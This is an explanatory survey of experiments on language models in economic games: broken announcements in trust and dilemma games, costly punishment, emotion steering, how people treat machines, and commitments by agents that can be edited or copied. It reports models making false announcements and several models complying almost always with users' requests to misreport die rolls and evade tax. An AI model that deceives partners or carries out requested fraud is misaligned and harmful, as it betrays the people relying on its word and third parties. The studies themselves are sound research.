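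Llama did the reverse in the Diner's Dilemma. It nearly always announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so it had the worst record of the three models for keeping its word and the best payoff, 2.99 a round. Ordering the cheap dish also lowered the bill the other diners shared. How often a model departs from its announcements is therefore a poor measure of how well it treats its partners.

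The models' trust ratings tracked honesty more closely than cooperation. When one Claude played with four GPT-5.2 players, or one GPT-5.2 with four Claudes, every player ordered the expensive dish throughout, which left the group worse off than if all had ordered the cheap one. Trust still rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5 as the players' announcements became accurate.

### When different models meet

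A single Llama did badly in the Diner's Dilemma against other models. When it announced first among four GPT-5.2 players, it averaged 0.82 a round and they averaged 2.37. Among four Claudes, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. When it announced last, after hearing the others, its average fell to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 players and −0.10 among Claudes.

Shi and colleagues attribute these losses to differences in how the models treat announcements. In their view, Llama behaves as if an announcement were a commitment, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT-5.2 and Claude behave as if announcements were not binding and order the expensive dish anyway. If that is right, a company that combines models from different developers can't assume that they will all treat announcements the same way.

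The evidence for this explanation is mixed. A diner who always orders the expensive dish can't average less than 2, so Llama must have lost money by ordering the cheap one. If the others always ordered the expensive dish, Llama's payoffs imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31 per cent of rounds among GPT-5.2 players and 52 per cent among Claudes. In all-Llama groups it ordered the cheap dish nearly every time, even though the other Llamas kept announcing the expensive one. That looks more like a general tendency to order the cheap dish than trust in what others say. Llama also departed from 98 per cent of its own announcements, which is hard to explain if it treated announcements as binding.

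The result also depended on the size of the minority. Two Llamas among three GPT-5.2 players averaged 4.38, while the GPT-5.2 players averaged about 1.5. Two Llamas among three Claudes still lost badly. The results suggest that one can't predict how a mixed group will behave by testing each model among its own copies.

### Returning money without a promise

Models have also played trust games in which nobody makes an announcement. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested three early chatbots, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, between November 2023 and January 2024. The trustor and the trustee each started with 12 points. The trustor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which were tripled, and the trustee could return any of the points they then held.

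In the one-shot version, the chatbots returned between 23 and 32 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the 82 women who had played a similar game in an earlier experiment. If a trustor sends all 12 points, the trustee holds 48, so the trustor needs 25 per cent back to break even. A trustor could therefore profit from trusting a chatbot, but would on average have lost money by trusting one of the women.

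The prospect of future dealings affected the chatbots less than it affected people. When people knew the game would last six rounds, they doubled their first-round return to 34 per cent. ChatGPT-4 returned 51 per cent, but Claude and Bard returned 17 to 21 per cent.

Across all the games Ou and colleagues ran, the personality assigned to a chatbot had about 2 to 2.5 times as much effect on the amounts it sent and returned as the choice of chatbot did. When told to play as selfish people in the one-shot game, Claude returned nothing, ChatGPT-4 returned 7 per cent and Bard returned 17 per cent. When told to be unselfish, they returned between 37 and 50 per cent.

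Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tested 20 more recent models, but mostly asked them to predict what someone else would return. They showed a model what five trustees had returned and asked it to estimate the share the next one would return. They then used its estimate to generate five new examples, showed it those, and repeated the process 30 times. The influence of the original examples faded, leaving the model's default estimate.

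People return 37.2 per cent of the tripled money on average, according to the meta-analysis that Yan and colleagues used. Ou and colleagues' percentages are lower partly because the total that could be returned includes the trustee's own 12 points. GPT-4.1's estimates of the return were closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast gave lower estimates. Some models, including Qwen2.5-72B, produced two separate clusters of estimates, as if for two types of trustee.

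A model that expects people to be stingy might still be generous itself. To check this, Yan and colleagues had models play the trustee, and they reported results for GPT-4.1. Its expectations correlated with its own returns at 0.82, but the human figures predicted those returns almost as well. The check is therefore weak evidence that the method measures how trustworthy a particular model is.

### Obedience, a different reading or a missing emotion

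The prompt's instruction to maximise the payout explains much of what the models did. A model that follows this instruction in a one-shot game has no reason to consider an announcement that someone else wrote for it, and several models behaved as if they hadn't considered it. The trust games also show how much a brief instruction can change a model's generosity. Claude's honesty after the first round of the Diner's Dilemma is also consistent with following the instruction, because its false announcements had not persuaded anyone to order the cheap dish.

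Obedience can't be the whole explanation, because every model received the same instruction, yet departure rates in the one-shot games ranged from 29 to 68 per cent. GPT-5.2 kept making false announcements in the Diner's Dilemma for ten rounds, although each copy earned exactly 2 every round and gained nothing from them. A player concerned only with its payout would have had no reason to continue making them or to stop.

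The models may also have understood an announcement as a statement of their current intentions, which they were free to revise. People make such statements too. Roger's friends would not feel wronged if he said he was going birdwatching and then stayed at home. This reading could excuse a model that changed its mind after hearing the others, but not one that announced the cheap dish after deciding to order the expensive one, because that announcement was already false.

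The explanation that the models lack guilt has the least direct support, because neither promise study measured their internal states. A player who felt no guilt would behave as these models did, but so might a person with an ordinary conscience who had been told to win. Some models may have treated these games like poker, where everyone expects bluffing.

For the same reason, it would be misleading to compare how often the models departed from their announcements with how often Charness and Dufwenberg's promisers betrayed their partners. Those students chose whether to promise, wrote to a real person and were not told to maximise their earnings. The repeated games are closer to that experiment, but every model had to announce something. Promises that the host asked for on the Dutch game show did not predict cooperation among people either.

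An experiment could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time. If models kept their word once researchers removed the instruction to maximise the payout, obedience to that instruction would be the main cause of the broken promises. If they kept it once the rules said that an announcement is a promise, they had been reading announcements as something else. If they still broke explicit promises they had chosen to make, researchers could check whether the guilt vector became active and whether steering the models towards guilt made them more reliable. Shi and colleagues recommend combining behavioural tests with measurements of internal states, and leave to future work whether tracking promises or penalising inconsistency would help.

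## Language models and the punishment of unfairness

In the promise games, models often did not do what they had announced when another action would earn them more points. In games about unfairness, however, several models give up points to punish an offender. Thieves have reason to avoid an owner who would retaliate no matter how much he lost by it, so a model that punished regardless of its own losses could in principle make very credible threats.

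### Paying to punish on a stranger's behalf

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people in a third-party punishment game. In each round, one player divides 30 points with a second player, who has to accept. The split ranges from 15 each to 20 for the first player and 10 for the second. An observer with 10 points can leave the split alone, or pay between 0 and 9 points to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The second player keeps his share either way. Six splits and ten costs make 60 rounds, each with a new pair of players.

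Before and after choosing, the observer rates how pleasant or unpleasant she feels, from −100 to 100, and how intense the feeling is. People enter these ratings by clicking on a grid, while models write two numbers.

The researchers tested 1,159 adults and 4,068 observers simulated by only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, and V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model played 1,017 characters, whose age, sex and personality scores matched those of real participants.

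All four models punished more often than people did. Other things being equal, the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for a person, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If a person punished 30 per cent of the time, o3-mini would punish 83 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 95 per cent.

People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models punished much more as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, and their punishment stayed near that level up to 20:10. Most models also responded less to the cost of punishing than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose.

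The second column of the table shows how closely punishment of unequal splits tracked the emotion observers reported before choosing. A negative figure means that the worse observers felt, the more they punished. For the last two columns, Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each choice and measured how strongly emotion and cost pushed its predictions towards punishment (positive) or away from it (negative).

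| Observer | Correlation between pleasant feeling and punishment | Push from emotion | Push from cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 0.57 | −0.23 |

The two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, gave more weight to the cost of punishing than DeepSeek-V3 did, but emotion still predicted their choices far better than it predicted people's. Between low and high costs, the estimated effect of unfairness on punishment through emotion fell by nearly half in people but tripled in o3-mini. A stronger effect at high cost would help an emotion back an expensive threat.

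### Newer models and other games

The newest of these four models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, dates from May 2025, and both developers have released several generations of models since.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports more recent, contrary evidence from simulations of a public goods game in which players could pay to penalise each other. Unlike the people in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the models punished higher contributors more, and the option to punish lowered cooperation. The models did not seem to be retaliating, because the punishment a model received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12). Whether the penalty was called a "punishment", a "fee" or a "deduction" did not explain the result.

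One possible reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues' game presents a single split, which a model can easily recognise as fair or unfair. In a public goods game, a model has to work out from several contributions who has taken advantage of whom. If models punish unfairness only in games as simple as the first, that tendency is of little use as a threat.

### What a reported emotion can show

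The correlations don't show that emotion caused the punishment. Describing a character with a high score for sensitivity to injustice could by itself lead a model both to report a strong emotion and to punish. The ratings also measured only how pleasant and how intense the emotion was, so they can't distinguish anger from disgust or distress.

Liu and colleagues therefore ran the game again without asking for emotions. Their estimates imply that asking for emotions roughly doubled the odds that people and o3-mini would punish, and multiplied the odds by more than five for DeepSeek-R1 and more than ten for DeepSeek-V3. They call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models.

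The experiment shows that the request increased punishment, but it is weaker evidence about emotion because the request also adds text to the model's context. A model that has just written "−80" about a split may then punish because accepting would be inconsistent with what it wrote. To check whether any rating task would have the same effect, the researchers had some people solve sums and click the answers on an identical grid, and this did not increase punishment. But the main text gives that comparison only for people, for whom the effect of reporting emotions was small.

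Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing a model's rating with a calm one before it chooses. If the model then punished less, the written number would be causing at least some of the punishment. They could also check whether the anger vector is active when nobody has asked about emotions, and whether suppressing it reduces punishment.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced sadness or disgust in language models playing the responder in an ultimatum game, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by steering. The sum to divide was between $5 and $15, and the models were given every whole-dollar offer below half. Earlier experiments had found that both emotions make people reject more unfair offers, and both had the same effect on most of the models.

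Prompting and steering may work differently. In one illustration, a prompted model deciding whether to gamble reasons, "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles". A model that reasons like this is following an instruction to act afraid. Steering adds no such instruction, but its effects were smaller and less reliable across the study's tasks. Lin and colleagues found that random vectors can change choices about as much as emotion vectors, which is another reason for caution.

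Tak and colleagues add that the ultimatum game is widely studied, so models may have learned from their training data how sad or disgusted people play it. One model, a version of Olmo3-7B trained to follow instructions, showed an effect that was weaker or in the wrong direction.

Even if the effect is real, it does not quite work as a threat, because the researchers induced the emotion before the model saw an offer and the proposer had done nothing to cause it. They also left out equal splits, so they could not check whether sadness made the model reject fair offers as well. If it did, a proposer would have less reason to be fair.

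The researchers tested anger on legal cases instead of bargaining. In one case, a salesman sells a car that he knows has a hidden defect, and the model rates how much he deserves blame and severe punishment. Steering models towards anger tended to make them harsher when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the effect was weaker in some models and reversed in others. Even within the story, the model loses no money by recommending a severe punishment, so these ratings can't show whether anger would outweigh a loss.

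### How much depends on the prompt

In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on *Outraged AI*, ran almost the same third-party punishment game with five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 again punished unequal splits almost regardless of cost, while Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished anyone. GPT-3.5 was among the most humanlike models, although Liu and colleagues found it the least humanlike of their four.

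Zhou and colleagues may have encouraged punishment with their prompt. They wrote that a split of exactly $15 each might be fair and that other splits "are not absolutely fair", so a model that punishes a 16:14 split could just be applying that sentence. They also asked for an emotion rating before each choice, a step that increased punishment in Liu and colleagues' study, and gave a sample answer in which an observer chose to punish.

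Instructions have similar effects in the ultimatum game. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models tend to reject low offers unless prompted to act purely as rational maximisers. How closely they match people depends on the model and the wording of the prompt.

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, told six models to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them divide $10 in each of 2,700 games. In their analysis, corrected in October 2026, models told to be greedy opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, and models told to be fair opened with a fair one in 848 of 900. The researchers expected greedy proposers to take at least 70 per cent of the money, but these proposers took only 60 to 64 per cent on average. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training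 models to be cooperative may have limited their greed.

Rejections in these games are also weak evidence of costly retaliation. The players had up to five rounds to agree, and only a rejection in the last round left both with nothing. In earlier rounds, a responder could reject an offer to try to get a better one. Even when both players were greedy, they agreed in about 94 per cent of games.

### Whether the punishment could deter anyone

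Punishment could not have deterred anyone in Liu and colleagues' game, because a computer had chosen the splits beforehand. But suppose a real first player knew how likely the observer was to punish him. He gets 15 points from an equal split. With a 20:10 split he gets 20, or nothing if she punishes him, so on average he does better to split equally if the chance of punishment is above 25 per cent. For a 16:14 split, the threshold is 6.25 per cent.

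An observer who nearly always punishes inequality would therefore deter all of it. If she punishes less often, and is as likely to punish a small inequality as a large one, the first player may do best to take as much as he can. For example, if she punishes every unequal split 20 per cent of the time, he averages 12.8 points from a 16:14 split, 15 from an equal split and 16 from a 20:10 split.

Indifference to cost would matter most when retaliation is expensive. In the Virginia Tech experiment, people punished grabs much less often as the price of punishing rose from $1 to $5. Robbing a responder who ignored the price would be as risky at $5 as at $1.

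However, the models may have ignored the cost because they had nothing to lose. A point was worth only a hundredth of a yuan to the human observers, but they would have received the money. A model never receives its points and has no use for them. The ultimatum prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes the tokens as having "real monetary value", but the model still has nothing to spend. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lack of real stakes may make models more rigid, and that the models may be applying a learned rule that unfairness deserves punishment.

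If a model bargaining for a user rejected an offer, the user would lose the money offered. These games don't show whether the model would still ignore that cost if its developer had trained it to protect the user's money. If it still ignored the cost, the user might get better offers but would lose money each time a threat to reject an offer failed.

The proposer needs to know what the model will do under its prompt, and a fixed rule would deter him as well as anger would. The cause of the rejections matters when he has to predict how the model will respond to a new situation. Rejections produced by a rule about unequal splits may stop when the unfairness takes a less familiar form, while those produced by something like anger may depend on how he words his offer.

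### A test with human proposers

An experiment could test whether people treat a model better when it punishes regardless of cost. The grabbing game suits this better than the ultimatum game, because a responder in the ultimatum game always gives up exactly what the proposer offered. With the payoffs given earlier, $7 for sharing and $17 for an unpunished grab, the first player earns more by sharing if the chance of punishment is above 10/17, or about 59 per cent.

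The first players would be people playing for real money. A model would play second on behalf of another participant, who would receive whatever the model kept and lose between $1 and $5 each time it punished a grab. Punishment would therefore have a real cost, though the model would not bear it.

The experimenters would first run the model many times to find two prompts. With the first, the model should punish about 80 per cent of grabs at every price. With the second, it should punish 80 per cent at $1 but only 20 per cent at $5. With either prompt, it should not punish players who share. Half of the first players would see an accurate record of the model's past choices at each price, and the other half would know only that they faced a language model.

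If the punishment deters people, those who see the records should share more often with the model that punishes regardless of price when the price is $5, and about equally often with both models when it is $1. Those who see no record can't tell the models apart, so they should treat them alike. A third group could face a simple program that punishes 80 per cent of grabs at random. If people share as often with the program, a reliable record is enough to deter them. Showing some players the model's emotion ratings too would test whether expressed anger adds to the record's effect.

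Using models as first players would be cheaper but could exaggerate the effect. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that when models are asked how others will react to someone breaking a social norm, they predict too much confrontation and too little gossip or inaction. A model might therefore give in to a threat that a person would ignore. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines whether people react differently to a rejection from a model than to one from a person.

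The experimenters should then reword the prompt without changing the rules and run the game again. If the model's punishment rate changed, first players who relied on its earlier record would either share when they had little to fear or grab and lose everything.

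## How people treat promises and anger from machines

Credibility depends on the audience as well as on whoever makes the promise or threat. A model that always kept its promises would gain little by making them if nobody believed it. People may not believe a machine's promises, may not fear its retaliation, and may feel less bound by promises they make to it. Researchers have come closest to studying the last of these problems.

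### Guilt towards machines

The titles of two early papers give their main findings: *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (de Melo and Gratch, 2015) and *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016).

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked why people cooperate less with machines. People might expect a machine to be selfish, or they might exploit a machine that they expect to cooperate. In their trust game, each player got 30 points if the trustor stayed out and 70 if she trusted the trustee and he honoured her trust. If he betrayed her, he got 100 and she got nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Some players faced another person and others faced an AI, which the researchers described as being developed to reason similarly to humans.

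Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American players. The table gives the share who cooperated.

| Role | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustor | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
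| Trustee whom the partner had trusted | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

American trustees were less than half as likely to honour an AI's trust as a person's. Low expectations can't explain this, because 83 per cent of trustees had expected the AI to trust them, compared with 79 per cent who expected this of a human partner. When they made their choice, they also knew that the AI had trusted them.

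People exploited the machine when they gained by it, not merely to finish ahead of it. In another of the 2021 games, betraying a cooperative partner left the partner with nothing, but it also halved the player's own earnings. About as many people cooperated with the AI (80 per cent) as with a person (86 per cent).

In another game, the partner did the player a favour that could not raise the partner's own earnings. The player could then split $2 equally or take it all. Forty-three per cent of players split the money with a human partner, compared with 22 per cent with an AI. Players who took everything felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI.

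In the trust game, trusting earns more on average than staying out if more than 43 per cent of trustees honour trust. A person who trusted these Americans would average about 53 points, but an AI would average about 24, less than the 30 it would keep by staying out. In Japan, an AI would average about 39, so it would gain by trusting.

Reports of guilt also differed between the countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans rated their guilt at 1.5 on average after exploiting a person and 0.7 after exploiting an AI. Japanese players averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and about the same after exploiting a person. As in Schniter and Sheremeta's survey, only people who had exploited their partner gave these ratings, so they leave out anyone whom guilt deterred. Karpus and colleagues say that the link between guilt and cooperation is only a correlation. They also had too few Japanese players to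 rule out that people in Japan exploit AIs somewhat more than they exploit people. Among Japanese players who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61 per cent cooperated with an AI and 69 per cent with a person, and the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Karpus and colleagues cite a survey in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can experience fear, pleasure and pain. Lee, Lucas and Gratch found that after a negotiation, people granted moral standing only to agents they thought capable of feeling. If such beliefs affect guilt, people's guilt towards machines could change as machines do. The Japanese data date from 2021 and the American data are older, so all these players made their choices before ChatGPT came out.

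None of these players had promised the machine anything. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal and a colleague, and reports that people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person, and that dishonest people preferred to deal with machines. Lying to a machine is closer to breaking a promise to it, but still not the same.

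Theories of promise-keeping disagree about promises made to machines. Under guilt aversion, such a promise should have little force if the trustee thinks the machine can't be disappointed. If Vanberg is right that people value keeping their word for its own sake, the trustee should still feel bound by it. An experiment in which trustees make promises to an AI would therefore help distinguish the two theories, and would also show whether a machine can rely on what people tell it.

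### Believing what a machine says

American trustors in the 2021 experiment were as ready to trust an AI as a person, and about equally likely to expect either to honour their trust (55 and 56 per cent). The researchers had likened the AI to humans, though, and people may think differently about chatbots they have used.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested 3,552 people across five games. In some pairs, a language model made the partner's decisions, either because the partner chose to delegate them or because a random draw assigned them to the model. People who faced the model trusted less and were less trustworthy than people who faced a human decision-maker, and they made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games.

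This is evidence of lower trust in a machine that has promised nothing. Charness and Dufwenberg's trustors were more willing to come in when they received notes from trustees. To test whether a machine's notes would have the same effect, experimenters could give trustors identical notes and tell some that a person wrote them and others that a language model did. They would also need one group paired with a person and another paired with a model, both without notes. If a note increased trust less when it came from the model, general distrust of machines would not explain the difference, and people would be discounting the model's promise itself.

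It would be sensible to discount machines' promises somewhat, because models in the promise games often did not do what they had announced. But a trustor who ignores every machine's promise loses the gains from dealing with a reliable one.

### Machines that look guilty or angry

An emotional display might make a machine more believable. *Reading people's minds from emotion expressions in interdependent decision making* (de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) found that the effect of a display depends on context. People responded more negatively to a smile from a competitive partner than to the same smile from a cooperative one. In a related experiment with virtual faces, people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more with agents that smiled after mutual cooperation than with agents that smiled after exploiting them.

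Gratch and de Melo call the process behind this "reverse appraisal". People work back from an emotional reaction to the beliefs and aims that would produce it. An agent that looks guilty after exploiting someone seems to regret the result, so it may cooperate next time. One that looks angry at a low offer seems to think the offer is unfair, so it may reject the next one.

The designer of an artificial agent chooses its facial expressions and can pair them with any behaviour. Frank's answer to the problem of mimics was that emotions are hard to fake, but a programmer can easily give an agent a guilty expression.

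When deciding how to treat a machine, people may rely more on its past decisions than on the emotions it displays. In *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions*, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with agents that showed cooperative or competitive displays, and reported how they felt after each round. The displays strongly affected how players felt, but the agent's previous decisions strongly affected how they played. A look of guilt or anger may therefore matter most at a first meeting, before the agent has a record.

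### Retaliation by a machine

A model can deter a greedy proposer only if he expects it to reject his offer. Chicken, one of the 2021 games, gives a rough idea of whether people think a machine will back down. If both players yield, they get 70 each, and if both stand firm, they get nothing. If only one yields, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. A player does better on average by standing firm if the chance that the partner will yield is above 40 per cent.

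In a game where two players each chose whether to yield or stand firm, people expected an AI to yield about as often as a person (70 and 67 per cent). Yet 44 per cent stood firm against the AI, compared with 31 per cent against a person. They seem to have been less reluctant to exploit the machine rather than less afraid of it. The gap was smaller when Karpus and colleagues repeated the game with different descriptions of the AI. Because players chose simultaneously, the game measures fear of a stubborn partner, not of one that punishes a wrong afterwards.

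Dvorak and colleagues found that people were less fair when a language model made their partner's decisions. Proposers would make lower offers if they didn't fear rejection, but also if they felt less guilt about making them.

Another question is whether people think it is appropriate for a machine to punish them. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Paweł Niszczota and Elia Antoniou asked people how socially appropriate various choices were. Participants could win a bonus by giving the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion. In the first experiment, 1,153 British adults judged 11 ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. In the second, 1,505 American adults judged whether it was appropriate to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. The large language model always acted on behalf of a person.

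| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The most appropriate split is more generous if a model divides the money | No, people preferred an equal split from both |
| A split is less appropriate if a model makes it | Yes, for 8 of the 11 splits |
| People mark a model down more for selfish splits than for generous ones | Yes |
| Rejecting a person's offer is less appropriate for a model than for a person | No clear difference |
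| Any such objection to a model's rejections is stronger for low offers | No clear difference |
| It is more appropriate for a person to reject an offer if a model made it | Yes overall, because of the generous offers |
| The extra licence to reject a model's offer is greater for low offers | No, it was greater for generous ones |

People therefore held a model to the same ideal as a person but judged it more harshly for falling short. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated giving the other player £4 out of £10 as 0.21 points worse when a model did it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that the odd result for generous offers arose because people think a model shouldn't give away the money of the person it represents.

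The most important finding about threats is that people did not clearly object to a model rejecting an offer on someone's behalf. A model's rejection of an offer of nothing scored 0.11 lower than a person's, but the researchers compared so many offers that this difference could be chance.

Retaliation can deter a thief who doesn't approve of it, but approval may affect what happens afterwards. Reuben and van Winden's experiment suggested that people are more likely to behave better after punishment if they think they did wrong. A proposer who thinks it acceptable for a model to reject a stingy offer has less reason to resent the rejection. Participants in the norm study only rated choices, so the study can't show how much they would offer a model that might turn them down.

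### Cheating through a machine

People can also have a machine act for them, which may make their own conscience restrain them less. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants reported the results of ten die rolls and earned from 1 to 6 cents a roll, with more for higher numbers.

The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways. About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who specified what the program should report for each roll. Among those who trained the program by choosing example data, about half chose the honest set. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15 per cent chose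 full accuracy.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat without telling it how. The dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would count as honest about 14 per cent of the time. The researchers got similar results with clearer labels, but some participants may still have seen the middle settings as a reasonable compromise. The fall in honesty from 95 to 75 per cent is stronger evidence, because those participants had to write down each false report.

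In a further experiment, 390 people gave written instructions to human agents and to language models. They did not clearly request more cheating from the models than from the people, but the models were more likely to comply. When the instructions called for reporting the maximum every time, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time. Many human agents reported honestly, although they lost money by refusing.

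The researchers then had people report earnings that were subject to a 35 per cent tax, which went to the Red Cross. Models complied with about 60 per cent of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on the specific misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well.

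An agent's conscience can make its employer's promises more credible. In the die-roll task, about 14 per cent of the instructions written for models asked for full cheating. If agents obeyed 98 per cent of those requests, full cheating would occur in about 14 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent if they obeyed 40 per cent. A human clerk's reluctance to lie gives people who deal with a firm some protection, which they lose if the firm replaces the clerk with a model that follows its instructions.

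Delegating to an agent can also make people's decisions fairer, as it did in four studies that de Melo, Marsella and Gratch report in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change*. Sharing money is a different task from reporting a die roll, and a person who programs an agent to share has to say in advance what he considers fair. The die-roll results likewise suggest that the form of the instructions matters. A firm that wanted others to trust its agent could require its staff to spell out what the agent may say, and let customers read those instructions.

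## Commitments by agents that can be edited and copied

A person who promises to repay a loan next month will probably have much the same conscience when the payment is due. But a software agent's developer can alter it overnight, run a thousand copies of it or delete it, so whatever made the agent's promise credible may be gone by the time the promise falls due.

### Who made the promise

Suppose a travel company's chat assistant, which calls itself Robin, promises a customer a refund within a month if her flight doesn't leave. The promise could have been made by the trained model, the copy of the model that was running, the character Robin or the company.

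The trained model is a file of numbers that its developer may supply to hundreds of businesses. If the model made the promise, the promise also binds a copy that works for a rival airline and has no record of it. The running copy that handled the conversation usually stops when the conversation ends. The character, Robin, can outlast both because the company can run it on a different model next week, but the company can also rewrite the instructions that set Robin's name, manner and policies. The company itself has a bank account, and a court can make it pay.

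The customer should therefore look to the company for a refund. But she will get it without a dispute only if the system that handles refunds receives a record of the promise and is disposed to honour it. Who can change that disposition matters more here than whether it involves any feeling.

### Changes between promise and performance

The developer can retrain the model, and the business that deploys it can change its instructions. In the trust games described earlier, telling Claude to play a selfish person was enough to make it return nothing. Anyone with access to the model's internal activity could also steer it away from guilt.

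The owner may replace the model altogether with one whose goals are closer to its own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than one with 80 per cent overlap. Shi and colleagues suggest that some models treat announcements as binding and others don't, so a successor may not recognise that a promise was made.

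In the trust game, the trustor gets 5 by staying out, 10 if the trustee honours her trust and 0 if the trustee betrays it. Suppose the trustee is a model that would keep its promise to honour her trust, but a changed version of it would not. Let *c* be the chance that the model is changed before it has to act. The trustor's expected payoff from trusting is then 10(1 − *c*), so she should trust only if *c* is at most one half.

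More generally, let staying out pay *S*, honoured trust *H* and betrayal *L*, and suppose a changed version would still keep the promise with probability *r*. She should trust if

*c*(1 − *r*) ≤ (*H* − *S*)/(*H* − *L*)

If betrayal cost her 10 instead of leaving her with nothing, the limit would fall from one half to one quarter.

Small risks of change add up. If retraining, new instructions and replacement each have an independent one-in-five chance of happening, the model has only a 51 per cent chance of staying unchanged. If the chance of a change is 5 per cent a month, someone who wants at least even odds that the model will stay unchanged should accept promises that fall due within 13 months and refuse longer ones.

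An operator may also change a model deliberately, to profit from breaking its promises. If the operator keeps what the model earns as trustee, it gains 4 from each broken promise. If rewriting the model's instructions costs 1,000, doing so is profitable only when it lets the operator escape more than 250 promises. A promise from a widely used assistant may therefore be less safe than the same promise from one that few people use.

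Elster thought that anyone whom guilt could deter would refuse a pill that removed it. With a model, the operator decides whether to make such a change.

The prospect of replacement also weakens the model's own reasons to behave well. In the repeated trust game, honouring trust earns at least as much as betraying it if the chance of another round is at least 4/9. A model that cared only about its own earnings would therefore do better to betray now if it put the chance of being replaced before the next round above 5/9. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that an advanced system that already expects its owner to switch it off has little more to fear from punishment.

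### New names and extra copies

People often punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him again. Suppose each round of the trust game is followed by another with probability 0.9. A trustee who always honours trust expects to earn 100 in total, while one who betrays once and is never trusted again expects 59. But if he can betray in every round and return each time under a new name, he expects 140. Exclusion then deters him only if each new name costs him more than 4.

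Trustors could protect themselves by refusing every newcomer once. A cheat who took a new name after each betrayal would then get 5 and 14 in alternate rounds, an average of 9.5, which is less than the 10 he would get by staying honest. Honest newcomers would get 5 instead of 10 in their first round. An operator of software agents can get around the rule by registering many names, letting them all sit out their first round together, and then using a different one for each betrayal.

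Copying can also make exclusion harsher. If trustors shut out all 100 copies of a model when one of them cheats, the copies lose future trust worth 4,500 for a gain of 4. The operator then has a strong reason to keep every copy honest, as long as trustors can tell which agents are copies.

Those who trust an agent also have to notice when its conduct changes. In a model that Han describes, some players check a partner every round until he has cooperated for long enough, then check only occasionally. When checking takes a lot of effort, these players do better than those who play tit-for-tat. Han expects people to rely on this habit more with artificial agents, whose conduct is harder to observe. An operator could exploit this by changing the agent once checks have become rare.

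### Programs that cooperate with their own copies

Software can also make some commitments that people can't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that commits to erasing private information. A person can promise to forget a secret but can't forget it at will.

Software can also be inspected before it acts. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined two people who each submit a computer program to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program can read the other's text, so both people could submit a program that cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

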